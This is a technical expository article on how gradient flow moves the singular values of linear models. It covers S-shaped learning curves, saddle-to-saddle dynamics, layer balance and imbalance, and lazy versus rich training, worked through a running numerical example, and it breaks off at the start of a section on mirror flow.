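# How gradient flow moves singular values in linear models, and when all modes grow equally

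## Singular values, gradient flow and three meanings of equal growth

A linear model computes its output by multiplying the input by a matrix. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the matrix in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The singular value decomposition makes these changes easier to understand than tracking individual entries, of which a large matrix may have millions. It splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In several models, each singular value follows its own differential equation. One can use these equations to work out which parts of a task the model learns first and, where many solutions fit the data, which one training reaches.

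### The singular value decomposition

Take the matrix M with rows (2.4, 3.2) and (0.8, −0.6). It sends the input (0.6, 0.8) to (4, 0), and it sends (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 1). Both inputs have length one and they are perpendicular; the two outputs are perpendicular as well. So M treats the two directions separately. It stretches one by a factor of 4, keeps the length of the other, and turns both. In symbols,

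M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ,

with strengths σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 1, input directions v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), and output directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1). Every real matrix has a decomposition like this, often written UΣVᵀ. The strengths are its singular values and the directions its singular vectors. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, call one singular value together with its two vectors a mode, and the word is convenient.

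The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Dropping the second mode of M leaves a rank-one matrix with rows (2.4, 3.2) and (0, 0). The squared entries of M add up to 17, which equals the sum of its squared singular values, 4² + 1², and the dropped mode accounts for only 1 of the 17. In this sense, a matrix with a few large singular values and many tiny ones is almost a low-rank matrix.

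### Gradient flow, linear networks and implicit bias

One step of gradient descent replaces a matrix W by W − η∇L(W), where L is the loss (the measure of error) and η is the learning rate. As η goes to zero the steps merge into a smooth curve that satisfies

dW/dt = −∇L(W).

This section analyzes gradient flow, but real training uses finite steps. Cohen and Razin (2024) point out in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* that many results about the flow carry over to gradient descent, either through a parallel analysis in discrete steps or through a bound on the distance between the two paths.

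A linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear functions that normally sit between layers. It multiplies the input by W₁, then by W₂, and so on up to W_N. The network computes only the product W = W_N⋯W₁, called the end-to-end matrix, so extra layers add nothing to what the model can express, but they do change how it trains. Even when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in W, it is generally not convex in the layers. Cohen and Razin argue that with two or more layers, the gradient vanishes when all the layers are zero. If the loss were convex in the layers, zero would therefore be the best solution, which it rarely is. In *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) find the model appealing because it has a non-convex loss and nonlinear training dynamics but can still be analyzed exactly.

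The squared loss adds up the squared differences between the model's outputs and the desired ones. It takes a very simple form when the inputs are whitened, meaning that their covariance is the identity matrix. Put n inputs in the columns of X and the desired outputs in the columns of Y. Whitening means XXᵀ/n = I, and expanding the square then gives

(1/2n)‖WX − Y‖² = ½‖W − M‖² + constant, with M = YXᵀ/n.

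Here ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) uses this reduction for a product of two factors. M is the target matrix, and its singular values are the signal strengths.

This loss has only one minimum in W, at W = M, so every run that reaches zero loss ends at the same end-to-end matrix. Runs can still take different paths to M, and so can have different matrices if they stop early. When the data don't fully determine W, the path also affects the final matrix. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys this effect, known as implicit bias, which is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

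Suppose the data fix three entries of a 2×2 matrix at 1 and contain no information about the upper right entry. Gradient flow on the matrix itself, started from zero, never moves that entry, because the loss does not depend on it. The result has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) and singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. This agrees with the rule Vardi gives for linear regression, that the flow ends at the best-fitting solution closest to its start. Setting the missing entry to 1 fits the data equally well, but gives singular values of 2 and 0, and so a matrix of rank one. In larger problems of this type, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that training a product of matrices from a start near zero favours low-rank completions. The size of the starting weights also matters. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*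 (2026) recounts that two-layer networks with diagonal layers minimize the sum of absolute values when the starting weights are vanishingly small, which favours sparse solutions, and minimize the Euclidean length when they are very large.

### The velocity of a singular value

Let W(t) be any matrix that changes smoothly with time. Differentiating its decomposition term by term gives

dW/dt = Σⱼ [ (dσⱼ/dt) uⱼvⱼᵀ + σⱼ (duⱼ/dt) vⱼᵀ + σⱼ uⱼ (dvⱼ/dt)ᵀ ].

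Now multiply by uᵢᵀ on the left and by vᵢ on the right. Different singular vectors on the same side are perpendicular, so every term with j ≠ i drops out. What remains is dσᵢ/dt plus two terms that contain uᵢᵀ(duᵢ/dt) and (dvᵢ/dt)ᵀvᵢ. Both are zero, because a vector of constant length can only move at right angles to itself. Hence

dσᵢ/dt = uᵢᵀ (dW/dt) vᵢ.

A singular value grows at a rate equal to the component of the update that maps its input direction onto its output direction. Arora and colleagues prove this formula for the end-to-end matrix of a linear network. The proof doesn't depend on training, and *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) applies the formula to a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. To keep the decomposition smooth, Arora and colleagues allow singular values to be negative and to appear in any order, so a mode keeps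 its label when its strength overtakes another's.

For a single matrix under squared loss, dW/dt = M − W, and the formula becomes dσᵢ/dt = uᵢᵀMvᵢ − σᵢ. This is not yet a closed equation, since the singular vectors generally turn as well. What turns them is the mixed part of the update, the numbers aᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ(dW/dt)vⱼ with i ≠ j, which connect the input direction of one mode to the output direction of another. With two modes in a 2×2 matrix, the equations of Arora and colleagues reduce to

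u₂ᵀ(du₁/dt) = (σ₁a₂₁ + σ₂a₁₂) / (σ₁² − σ₂²),

and v₁ turns by the same formula with a₁₂ and a₂₁ exchanged. Suppose W is diagonal with singular values 2 and 1, and the update consists of a single entry, 0.3, in the upper right corner. Neither singular value has any velocity at that moment. Yet u₁ turns towards u₂ at 0.1 radians per unit of time, and v₁ turns towards v₂ at 0.2. The denominator also shows that modes of nearly equal strength can turn very fast.

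The singular vectors do not rotate if they start aligned with those of the target. If W = UΣVᵀ and M = UDVᵀ, then the update M − W = U(D − Σ)Vᵀ is diagonal in the basis given by U and V. U and V therefore stay fixed, and each singular value follows its own equation, dσᵢ/dt = sᵢ − σᵢ, where the signal strength sᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of D.

Alignment is a stronger condition in a network with several layers. Neighbouring layers must share singular vectors where they meet, and the outer singular vectors must match the target's. Wendin and Altafini call this full condition "decoupled" and use "aligned" for layers that match each other but not necessarily the target. They prove that the flow preserves the full condition but not, in general, the weaker one. Arora and colleagues show a converse for networks of two or more layers. If the end-to-end matrix starts with distinct, nonzero singular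 values, its singular vectors can stay constant only when they line up with those of the gradient.

### What the flow acts on

The velocity formula holds whatever drives the matrix, but dW/dt depends on which variables the training procedure adjusts. The simplest choice is the matrix W itself. If the procedure adjusts two factors instead, with W = W₂W₁, the product rule gives

dW/dt = −W₂W₂ᵀ∇L(W) − ∇L(W)W₁ᵀW₁.

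Suppose the layers are aligned and each has singular value √σ in a given mode. Then the mode moves at dσ/dt = −2σ uᵀ∇L(W)v. For the same loss and gradient, this differs from the single-matrix rate only by the factor 2σ. A mode of strength 0.01 therefore moves fifty times more slowly than it would in a single matrix, and a mode of strength 2 moves four times as fast. Cohen and Razin describe the effect as a built-in preconditioner, which rescales the gradient to promote movement in directions the matrix has already taken.

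Some analyses track a matrix of outputs, Z = WX, with one column per training example. Flow on W moves this matrix by dZ/dt = −(∇L)XᵀX, where the gradient is with respect to Z. If the inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length one, XᵀX is the identity, and flow on the weights is the same as flow directly on the outputs. For classifiers, the outputs are logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) derives equations for the singular values of a logit matrix under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In these equations, the velocity of each singular value contains that value as a factor, much as in the two-layer product, so the logarithm of the singular value changes at a rate set by the slope of the loss.

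### Three meanings of equal growth

The statement that all modes grow equally can mean at least three things, and they lead to different matrices.

*Equal speed* means that all modes still below their targets grow by the same amount per unit of time. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives an example for spectral gradient flow, which sets every nonzero singular value of each update to one. If two factors start at zero, then σₖ(t) = min(t², sₖ).

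*Equal relative growth* means that all modes cover the same fraction of the way to their targets in the same time, so a mode with four times the signal has to move four times as fast. The equation dσᵢ/dt = sᵢ − σᵢ has this property because the remaining distance, sᵢ − σᵢ, shrinks at the same percentage rate in every mode.

*Equalization* means that the ratios between singular values tend to one, whatever the initial ratios were. The differences between the values need not vanish, and equalization can involve only some of the modes. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) gives conditions under which the large modes in the deeper classifiers it analyses are "drawn to equality" while the small ones keep shrinking relative to them.

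The numbers below illustrate each meaning. The first two examples use signal strengths 4 and 1 and start at zero. The equalization example uses invented values.

| Meaning | Moment | First mode | Second mode | What the modes have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | t = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| | t = 1 | 1 | 1 | a gain of 0.75 |
| Equal relative growth | t = 0.69 | 2 | 0.5 | half the way covered |
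| | t = 1.39 | 3 | 0.75 | three quarters covered |
| Equalization | early | 0.03 | 0.01 | ratio 3 |
| | late | 50 | 49 | ratio 1.02 |

If training stops early, equal relative growth leaves a scaled-down copy of the target matrix, with the ratio of 4 to 1 intact. Under equal speed, a run that stops at t = 1 has learned the weak mode completely but only a quarter of the strong one. If the run continues to t = 2, the singular values reach 4 and 1, so equal speed alone does not make them equal at the end. They can become equal in the long run only if the loss does not set unequal finite targets for the modes.

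Two neighbouring layers are balanced when W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, which gives them the same nonzero singular values. The modes can still differ from one another. For example, two aligned layers that each have singular values 2 and 1 are balanced, and their product has singular values 4 and 1. Conversely, a layer with singular values 4 and 4 followed by one with 0.25 and 0.25 gives a product with equal modes, though the layers are far from balanced. Gradient flow conserves balance, and Cohen and Razin note that an initialization near zero is always close to balanced. As Wendin and Altafini show, balance makes the layers share singular vectors with each other, but the outermost singular vectors may not align with the target's.

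### A running example for squared loss

We can compare the squared-loss cases on one small problem. The loss is ½‖W − M‖², where M has singular values 4 and 1, like the matrix above. The learning rate is one, so each trained matrix changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The initialization is aligned, and both singular values of the end-to-end matrix start at 0.01.

The rotation formula would divide by zero here because the two starting values are equal, but this causes no real difficulty. When singular values coincide, turning their input and output vectors together leaves the matrix unchanged, so the choice of vectors is partly free (*Fast Differentiable SVD on GPU via Polar Decomposition*, 2026). For the M above, the start with rows (0.006, 0.008) and (0.008, −0.006) allows a choice that matches the target's vectors. A start at 0.01 times the identity also has two singular values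 of 0.01, but it allows no such choice, because it pairs each input direction with itself, while M pairs (0.6, 0.8) with (1, 0).

The initial loss is ½(3.99² + 0.99²), or about 8.45. Learning only the strong mode would reduce it to roughly 0.5, while learning only the weak mode would leave it near 8. The end-to-end singular values start at 0.01 regardless of depth, so with balanced layers, each layer's singular values start at 0.1 in a two-layer model and about 0.215 in a three-layer model.

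The two modes initially grow at speeds of 3.99 and 0.99 in a single matrix, and at 0.0798 and 0.0198 in a balanced two-layer product. The ratio is about four to one in both cases, but in the product a mode's speed also rises with its size, so the strong mode's lead helps it pull further ahead.

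## Squared loss with one or two layers and an aligned start

With whitened inputs, each aligned mode of a single matrix follows the equation for equal relative growth, dσ/dt = s − σ. If the mode starts at σ₀, the solution is

σ(t) = s + (σ₀ − s)e^(−t).

In the running example, the strong mode reaches half of its target at t = 0.69 and the weak mode at t = 0.68. The weak mode is slightly earlier because the starting value of 0.01 is a larger fraction of its target, 1, than of the strong mode's target, 4.

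A start at zero needs no special alignment. The whole matrix follows the same formula as its modes, W(t) = M + (W(0) − M)e^(−t), so from zero it moves in a straight line towards M and has M's singular vectors throughout.

### One layer, inputs of unequal variance

Real inputs are rarely whitened. Let C = XXᵀ/n be the input covariance and YXᵀ/n the correlation matrix between inputs and desired outputs. The flow is then dW/dt = YXᵀ/n − WC. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, write down its solution for any start. When C is invertible, it reads

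W(t) = W* + (W(0) − W*)e^(−tC),

where W* is the least-squares solution. Along an input direction with variance λ, the error decays at rate λ.

These directions need not be the singular vectors of the correlation matrix. If they differ, the modes mix and the simple picture breaks down. If they coincide, the data are *jointly diagonalizable*: the same vectors vᵢ are the principal directions of the inputs, with variances λᵢ, and the input singular vectors of the correlation matrix, with singular values cᵢ. Mode i then has the target sᵢ = cᵢ/λᵢ and obeys

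dσᵢ/dt = λᵢ(sᵢ − σᵢ).

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, study a classification problem that meets the condition exactly. The inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, and the class means are perpendicular and equally long. With means of length 1, noise of variance 0.125, and classes that make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data, their formulas give rates of 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325. Starting from zero, the three modes reach half of their targets at t = 1.11, 1.63 and 2.13. So even a single matrix learns the common classes earlier, but the half-times depend only on the input variance, and every mode begins to rise immediately.

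### Two layers: from matrices to one equation per mode

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the two-layer case. With whitened inputs and W = W₂W₁, the flow is

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁), dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

Every weight appears in the equations of many others, in products of up to three. To untangle them, Saxe and colleagues describe the layers in terms of the target's modes, M = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Let aᵢ = W₁vᵢ be the hidden activity that the input direction vᵢ produces, and let bᵢ = W₂ᵀuᵢ be the weights from the hidden units to the output direction uᵢ. The dot product aᵢ·bᵢ is then the strength with which the network currently represents mode i, and the flow becomes

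daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ)bᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aᵢ·bⱼ)bⱼ,

with the same equation for bᵢ after exchanging a and b. While the network underestimates a mode, the first term pulls aᵢ and bᵢ towards each other and lengthens them. The sum pushes aᵢ away from the b vectors of all other modes.

An aligned start makes the sum vanish. Suppose aᵢ and bᵢ both point along a unit vector rᵢ in the space of hidden units, and the rᵢ of different modes are perpendicular. Then aᵢ·bⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j. What remains of the derivative also points along rᵢ, so the vectors never leave their directions and only their lengths a and b change:

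da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides identical, so a² − b² stays constant. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry. Doubling a and halving b, for example, changes neither the product nor the loss, and by Noether's theorem a continuous symmetry of this kind comes with a conserved quantity.

The matrix version of the conservation law holds without alignment or squared loss. If G = −∇L(W), then dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ. The products W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ plus its transpose, so their difference is constant. Layers that start balanced therefore stay balanced. Wendin and Altafini count up to d(d + 1)/2 conserved quantities for each hidden layer with d units. Their five-layer example network has 198 weights and 84 conservation laws.

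Conservation also explains why small starting weights lead to nearly balanced layers later. Suppose one layer starts at 0.1 in some mode and the other at 0.05. The difference of their squares is 0.0075 and stays constant. When the product reaches 4, the two values are about 2.001 and 1.999, so they differ by less than 0.1%, compared with a factor of two at the start.

If the layers are exactly balanced, a = b = √σ, and the product rule gives dσ/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab), or

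dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

### The S-shaped curve

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of populations that grow towards a ceiling. An easy way to solve it is to follow q = σ/(s − σ), the ratio of what the model has learned to what remains. Differentiating gives dq/dt = 2sq, so q grows exponentially at the constant rate 2s for the entire run. Solving for σ,

σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

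The mode is halfway to its target when q = 1, which happens at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/σ₀ − 1).

In the running example, that is ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75 for the strong mode and ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.30 for the weak one. The table compares the two models.

| Time | One layer, strong mode | One layer, weak mode | Two layers, strong mode | Two layers, weak mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
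| 1 | 2.53 | 0.64 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 3.11 | 0.78 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2.3 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 0.98 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

Early on, σ is much smaller than s and the equation is approximately dσ/dt = 2sσ, so the mode grows exponentially at a rate that depends on its target and hardly at all on its current size. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this to feedback between the layers, in which the weight in each layer multiplies the gradient of the other, so each weight changes faster as the other grows.

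Exponential growth at different rates turns small differences into large ones. While two modes that start equal are both small, their ratio is e^(2(s₁ − s₂)t). In the running example, the ratio climbs from 1 to more than 50 at about t = 0.9, when the strong mode is close to its final value and the weak one has barely grown, and then falls to 4.

Stopping early gives very different results in the two models. At t = 1.2, the two-layer model has a loss of 0.41 and singular values of 3.89 and 0.10, so it is nearly rank one. The single matrix reaches the same loss at t = 1.51 with singular values of 3.12 and 0.78, which makes it roughly a scaled-down copy of the target.

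The stages separate more clearly when the start is smaller. The climb from 10 to 90 percent of the target takes ln(81)/(2s), about 2.2/s, however small σ₀ is, but the delay before the climb increases with ln(1/σ₀). For signals of 1 and 0.9, the two modes reach their halfway points only 0.2 apart in time from a start at 0.01, and 0.7 apart from a start at one millionth. Separating them by 2.2, the length of the climb for the stronger signal, would take a start below 10⁻¹⁷. Modes with similar signals therefore overlap in practice, and Nam and colleagues likewise expect stage-like training only when the time scales differ enough.

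In a two-layer model, a mode with no signal obeys dσ/dt = −2σ² and decays slowly. Starting from 0.01, it takes until t = 50 to halve, compared with t = 0.69 for a single matrix. Two-layer training therefore leaves most of the initial noise in place, which is harmless only because the noise starts small.

With jointly diagonalizable inputs of unequal variance, the equation becomes dσᵢ/dt = 2λᵢσᵢ(sᵢ − σᵢ), and Gidel and colleagues give its solution. The early growth rate is 2λᵢsᵢ = 2cᵢ, so the strength of the correlation sets the order of learning. In a linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, the correlation matrix is the input covariance, so the data are always jointly diagonalizable and every mode has a target of 1. Two layers still learn the modes one after another, in order of variance. Gidel and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic inputs of dimension 20, built from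 five factors with variances from 4 down to 1/4. The sum of the singular values rose in steps for two layers, one per component, and without steps for a single matrix.

### Plateaus and saddle points

The same delays shape the loss curve. If both modes of the running example start at one millionth instead of 0.01, the two-layer loss is still 8.49 at t = 1. It drops to 0.50 by t = 2.5 and only to 0.48 by t = 5, then falls to 0.005 by t = 8.

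The flat stretches occur when training passes near saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some directions. Wendin and Altafini survey the theory of these points. If the hidden layers are wide enough and the signals are distinct and nonzero, the gradient can vanish only where the end-to-end matrix reproduces each of the target's modes exactly or lacks it entirely. The loss there is half the sum of the squared missing signals. For signals of 4 and 1, the possible values are 8.5, 8, 0.5 and 0. Points with zero loss are minima, and the rest are saddles.

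The flow lingers near the saddle at singular values of 4 and 0 because neither mode moves there. The strong mode has reached its target, and the weak mode's speed, 2σ(1 − σ), is zero at σ = 0. At t = 3 in the run above, the weak mode is at about 0.0004, so the network is very close to this saddle. It leaves only once the weak mode has grown exponentially to a visible size. A single matrix with whitened inputs has no saddles, since its gradient M − W is zero only at W = M.

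Gidel and colleagues make this picture exact in the limit of vanishing starting weights. The delay before each mode grows increases without bound as the weights shrink, so they rescale time. If each layer starts at e^(−δ) and time is measured in units of δ, then as δ grows, the curve for mode i approaches a step from zero to its target at time 1/cᵢ. In the running example, the steps occur at 1/4 and 1. When the layers start at 0.001, δ is 6.9, and the predicted times in the original units, δ/cᵢ, are 1.73 and 6.91, close to the exact halfway points of 1.90 and 6.91.

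Between the k-th step and the next, the network has learned the k modes with the strongest correlations. With whitened inputs, these modes form the best rank-k approximation to M, so training passes through the best solution of each rank in turn. Gidel and colleagues also state this result for unequal input variances, but there it needs an extra condition. Learning mode i lowers the loss by cᵢ²/(2λᵢ), so the modes with the largest cᵢ may not be the ones that lower it most. For example, a mode with c = 2 and λ = 4 is learned before one with c = 1.5 and λ = 1, but it lowers the loss by 0.5 rather than 1.125. The best rank-one solution would therefore contain the second mode.

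Ordinary gradient descent follows the same sequence if its steps are small enough. The usual argument that small steps stay close to the flow covers only a fixed length of time, but here the run gets longer as the initial weights get smaller. Gidel and colleagues therefore bound the discrete path directly, for data that are exactly jointly diagonalizable. Their limit on the learning rate depends on the largest correlation and the gaps between neighbouring ones, but not on the length of the run. For signals of 4 and 1, any learning rate below 0.125 is small enough.

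*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) reports that, in a similar limit, a network with a start of size ρ spends a time of order log(1/ρ) near each saddle and then moves to the next in a time of order one. After a time τ·log(1/ρ), the remaining loss comes from the modes with signals below 1/(2τ).

### How close real data come

Gidel and colleagues tested joint diagonalizability on three image datasets. They rewrote the input covariance in the basis of the correlation matrix's singular vectors, where it would be diagonal if the condition held, and computed the ratio of the off-diagonal part's size to that of the whole. The ratio was 0.028 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.030 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 0.17 for ImageNet (a larger photo collection, scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels). A corresponding index for the stricter assumption of whitened inputs was about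 0.7 on all three. This is larger by factors of about 25, 23 and 4, not the two orders of magnitude that Gidel and colleagues state, and even these factors are rough because the two indices are normalized differently.

The measurements support the S-curve as an approximation, but they don't meet the assumptions of the theorem about steps. If the off-diagonal part has size ε, Gidel and colleagues bound the error in the weights by ε·e^(kt²) for some constant k, and this bound soon becomes too large to be useful. Their theorem covers the later steps only if ε is as small as e^(−δ² ln δ), which is about 10⁻⁴⁰ for layers that start at 0.001.

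Simulations are more encouraging than the bound. Vasudeva and colleagues drew finite samples from their Gaussian classes, so joint diagonalizability no longer held exactly, and started a one-layer model from random weights. The measured curves stayed close to the formulas. Saxe and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network from small random weights on 32 perpendicular inputs with hierarchically related features. The predicted and measured S-curves matched reasonably well, although interference between the modes delayed learning somewhat. A nonlinear tanh network behaved similarly on this task, but they warn that this may not hold for other tasks.

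### Saddle-to-saddle learning without alignment

Small random weights are not aligned, so the derivation above doesn't cover them. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, proved a similar result for the first stage of training. They let the starting weights shrink to zero and assume that the gradient at zero has a single largest singular value. For whitened inputs, this means that one signal is stronger than all others. The flow then leaves the origin along a path on which the network acts as if each hidden layer had only one unit, and it approaches a saddle of rank one. This happens with certainty for two or three layers, and with probability at least one half for more. For two layers, the escape time is proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, as in the aligned case.

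Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the flow continues through saddles of rising rank until it reaches a minimum. This would be a greedy search for a low-rank solution, which tries to fit the data with rank one and adds another rank only if that fails. Such a search can affect the final matrix when the data don't specify every entry. In one of their runs, a four-layer network was trained to complete a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3, and the loss showed three plateaus, at the origin and at two later saddles. The conjecture lacks a full proof because the flow might approach a saddle along a direction from which it can't escape. In the aligned model, this would correspond to a weak mode that starts at exactly zero and so never grows.

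*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for several kinds of linear network and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but calls the whole course of training an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Two papers from 2026 narrow this gap. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* extends the saddle-to-saddle description to a general class of two-layer networks with diagonal layers, and to deeper ones that start in generic directions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* proves the full sequence of saddles for networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, when the training inputs are perpendicular. The rank increases by one from each saddle to the next.

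The order in which modes are learned is less certain than the plateaus. According to Wendin and Altafini, the strongest mode in the aligned and balanced model is sure to be learned first only if all modes start at the same small value. A weak mode with a large enough lead at the start can overtake a strong one, even with perfectly balanced layers. Aligned modes evolve independently, so nothing corrects such a lead. Wendin and Altafini leave open whether modes that do interact are always learned in sequence.

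## Squared loss with large, unequal or random starting weights

The balanced S-curve requires two layers of equal strength. Suppose instead that an aligned mode has factors a and b of different sizes. Its strength is still σ = ab, and the flow still conserves C = a² − b². Then

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b² = C² + 4σ².

The mode moves at speed (a² + b²)(s − σ), as before, so

dσ/dt = (s − σ)√(C² + 4σ²).

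With C = 0 this is the logistic equation. When |C| is much larger than the targets, the square root stays close to |C| throughout training, and the equation becomes dσ/dt ≈ |C|(s − σ). This is the equation for a single matrix, sped up by a factor of |C|.

In the running example, with C = 10 for both modes and the same initial end-to-end strength of 0.01, one layer starts at 3.16 in each mode and the other at 0.003. The square root rises from 10 to 12.8 for the strong mode and to 10.2 for the weak one, so the two modes approach their targets at nearly the same relative rate. The table gives the time each mode takes to get halfway.

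| C | Strong mode halfway | Weak mode halfway | Ratio of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 1.72 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.068 | 1.02 |

With C = 10, the loss reaches 0.41 at t = 0.14, when the singular values are 3.12 and 0.76. The single matrix had almost the same values at that loss, while the balanced model was nearly rank one. Unequal layers therefore remove the low-rank bias of early stopping and restore equal relative growth.

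This works only if the modes have the same |C|. If the strong mode has C = 1 and the weak one has C = 10, the weak mode gets halfway first, at time 0.068, and the strong one gets halfway at time 0.33.

Imbalance also removes the saddle at zero. A balanced mode that starts at −0.01 rises to zero and stops there, because its speed is 2|σ|(s − σ). With C ≠ 0, it crosses zero at speed s|C| and continues toward s. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) use this to guarantee that the loss of one mode shrinks at the relative rate 2√(C² + 4σ²), which is never below 2|C|.

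Large balanced weights don't have the same effect. Letting σ₀ grow without limit in the S-curve formula gives σ(t) = s/(1 − e^(−2st)), so each mode falls towards its target from above, without a plateau. The strong mode still settles first. At t = 0.5 it is at 4.07, within 2% of its target, while the weak mode is at 1.58, which is 58% above its target.

### Matrix solutions through Riccati equations

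Without alignment the modes interact, and one equation per mode is no longer enough. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, got around this by following products of the weights. Stack W₁ᵀ on top of W₂ to form a tall matrix Q. The product QQᵀ has four blocks: the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁, its transpose, and the two products W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ. For whitened inputs and balanced layers,

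d(QQᵀ)/dt = F QQᵀ + QQᵀF − (QQᵀ)²,

where F has the target M in its lower left block, Mᵀ in its upper right block and zeros elsewhere. An equation like this, quadratic in the unknown matrix, is a matrix Riccati equation. The logistic equation is a one-dimensional example. Writing Q₀ for the starting value of Q, the solution is

QQᵀ(t) = e^(tF)Q₀ [I + ∫₀ᵗ Q₀ᵀe^(2τF)Q₀ dτ]⁻¹ Q₀ᵀe^(tF).

The nonzero eigenvalues of F are the signal strengths and their negatives. Together, the two outer factors amplify the part of the start along mode i by e^(2sᵢt), the same early growth as in the aligned case. The inverse in the middle eventually stops this growth. The singular vectors of the start can point in any direction.

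Fukumizu's solution requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs and starting matrices of full rank. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (Braun, Dominé and colleagues) extended it to unequal numbers of inputs and outputs, and rewrote it using only decaying exponentials because the original form is often numerically unstable. The extended solution still assumes balanced starting matrices. *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models* (Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues, 2021) showed that the conservation laws make the flow solvable without requiring the starting weights to be small, balanced or aligned.

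*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) gives a more explicit formula for unbalanced layers. It assumes that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, which gives every mode the same imbalance, and that the hidden layer is as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. F then gains diagonal blocks of −λ/2 and λ/2, and each signal s in its spectrum becomes √(s² + λ²/4). Twice this is √(λ² + 4s²), the one-mode rate near the target with |C| = |λ|. When |λ| is large, every aligned mode covers about a fraction 1 − e^(−|λ|t) of the distance to its target by time t. The paper also proves that LeCun initialization, a common recipe for random starting weights, approaches the equal-imbalance condition in very wide networks.

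### Lazy and rich training

Researchers call training *lazy* when the weights change the output while the factors that multiply the gradient, here W₂W₂ᵀ and W₁ᵀW₁, hardly change. In *rich* training, those factors change a great deal and take on the structure of the task. The run with C = 10 is lazy, but its two layers end up very different. The large layer moves from 3.16 in both modes to 3.38 and 3.18, so its modes stay nearly equal. The small layer grows from 0.003 in both modes to 1.18 and 0.31, close to the 4 to 1 ratio of the signals. Dominé and colleagues find that, in general, only the layer that starts small takes on the structure of the task.

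The kind of training that occurred cannot always be inferred from the speed of learning. Braun and colleagues trained networks from large but balanced weights. The loss fell quickly and exponentially, as in lazy training, yet both layers ended with the structure of the task. Networks that started from large, unbalanced random weights learned equally fast, but their hidden layers lacked that structure.

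Which layer is larger can also matter once the start is not aligned. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solve a network with one hidden unit, which has input weights w and a single output weight a. If a is large, w quickly turns to the target direction and training is lazy. If w is large, the network first fits the target as well as it can along the starting direction of w, and then has to turn w. The cosine φ of the angle between w and the target then obeys

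dφ/dt = (s²/|C|) φ(1 − φ²),

where s is the length of the target. With |C| = 10 and s = 1, the first phase has a rate of about 10 and the turn a rate of 0.1. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime.

Wider networks show the same effect when the hidden layer is narrower than the inputs or the outputs. A network that narrows from input to output trains lazily if its second layer starts with much larger weights than its first, and a network that widens trains lazily if its first layer starts with much larger weights. With the opposite imbalance, the directions available at the start cannot represent the target, so lazy training stalls before fitting the target and the weights have to change direction. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the inputs and the outputs, training is lazy whichever layer has the much larger weights.

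### The mirror flow on singular values

When many matrices fit the data, the imbalance can affect which one training favours. Dividing the one-mode equation by its square root gives

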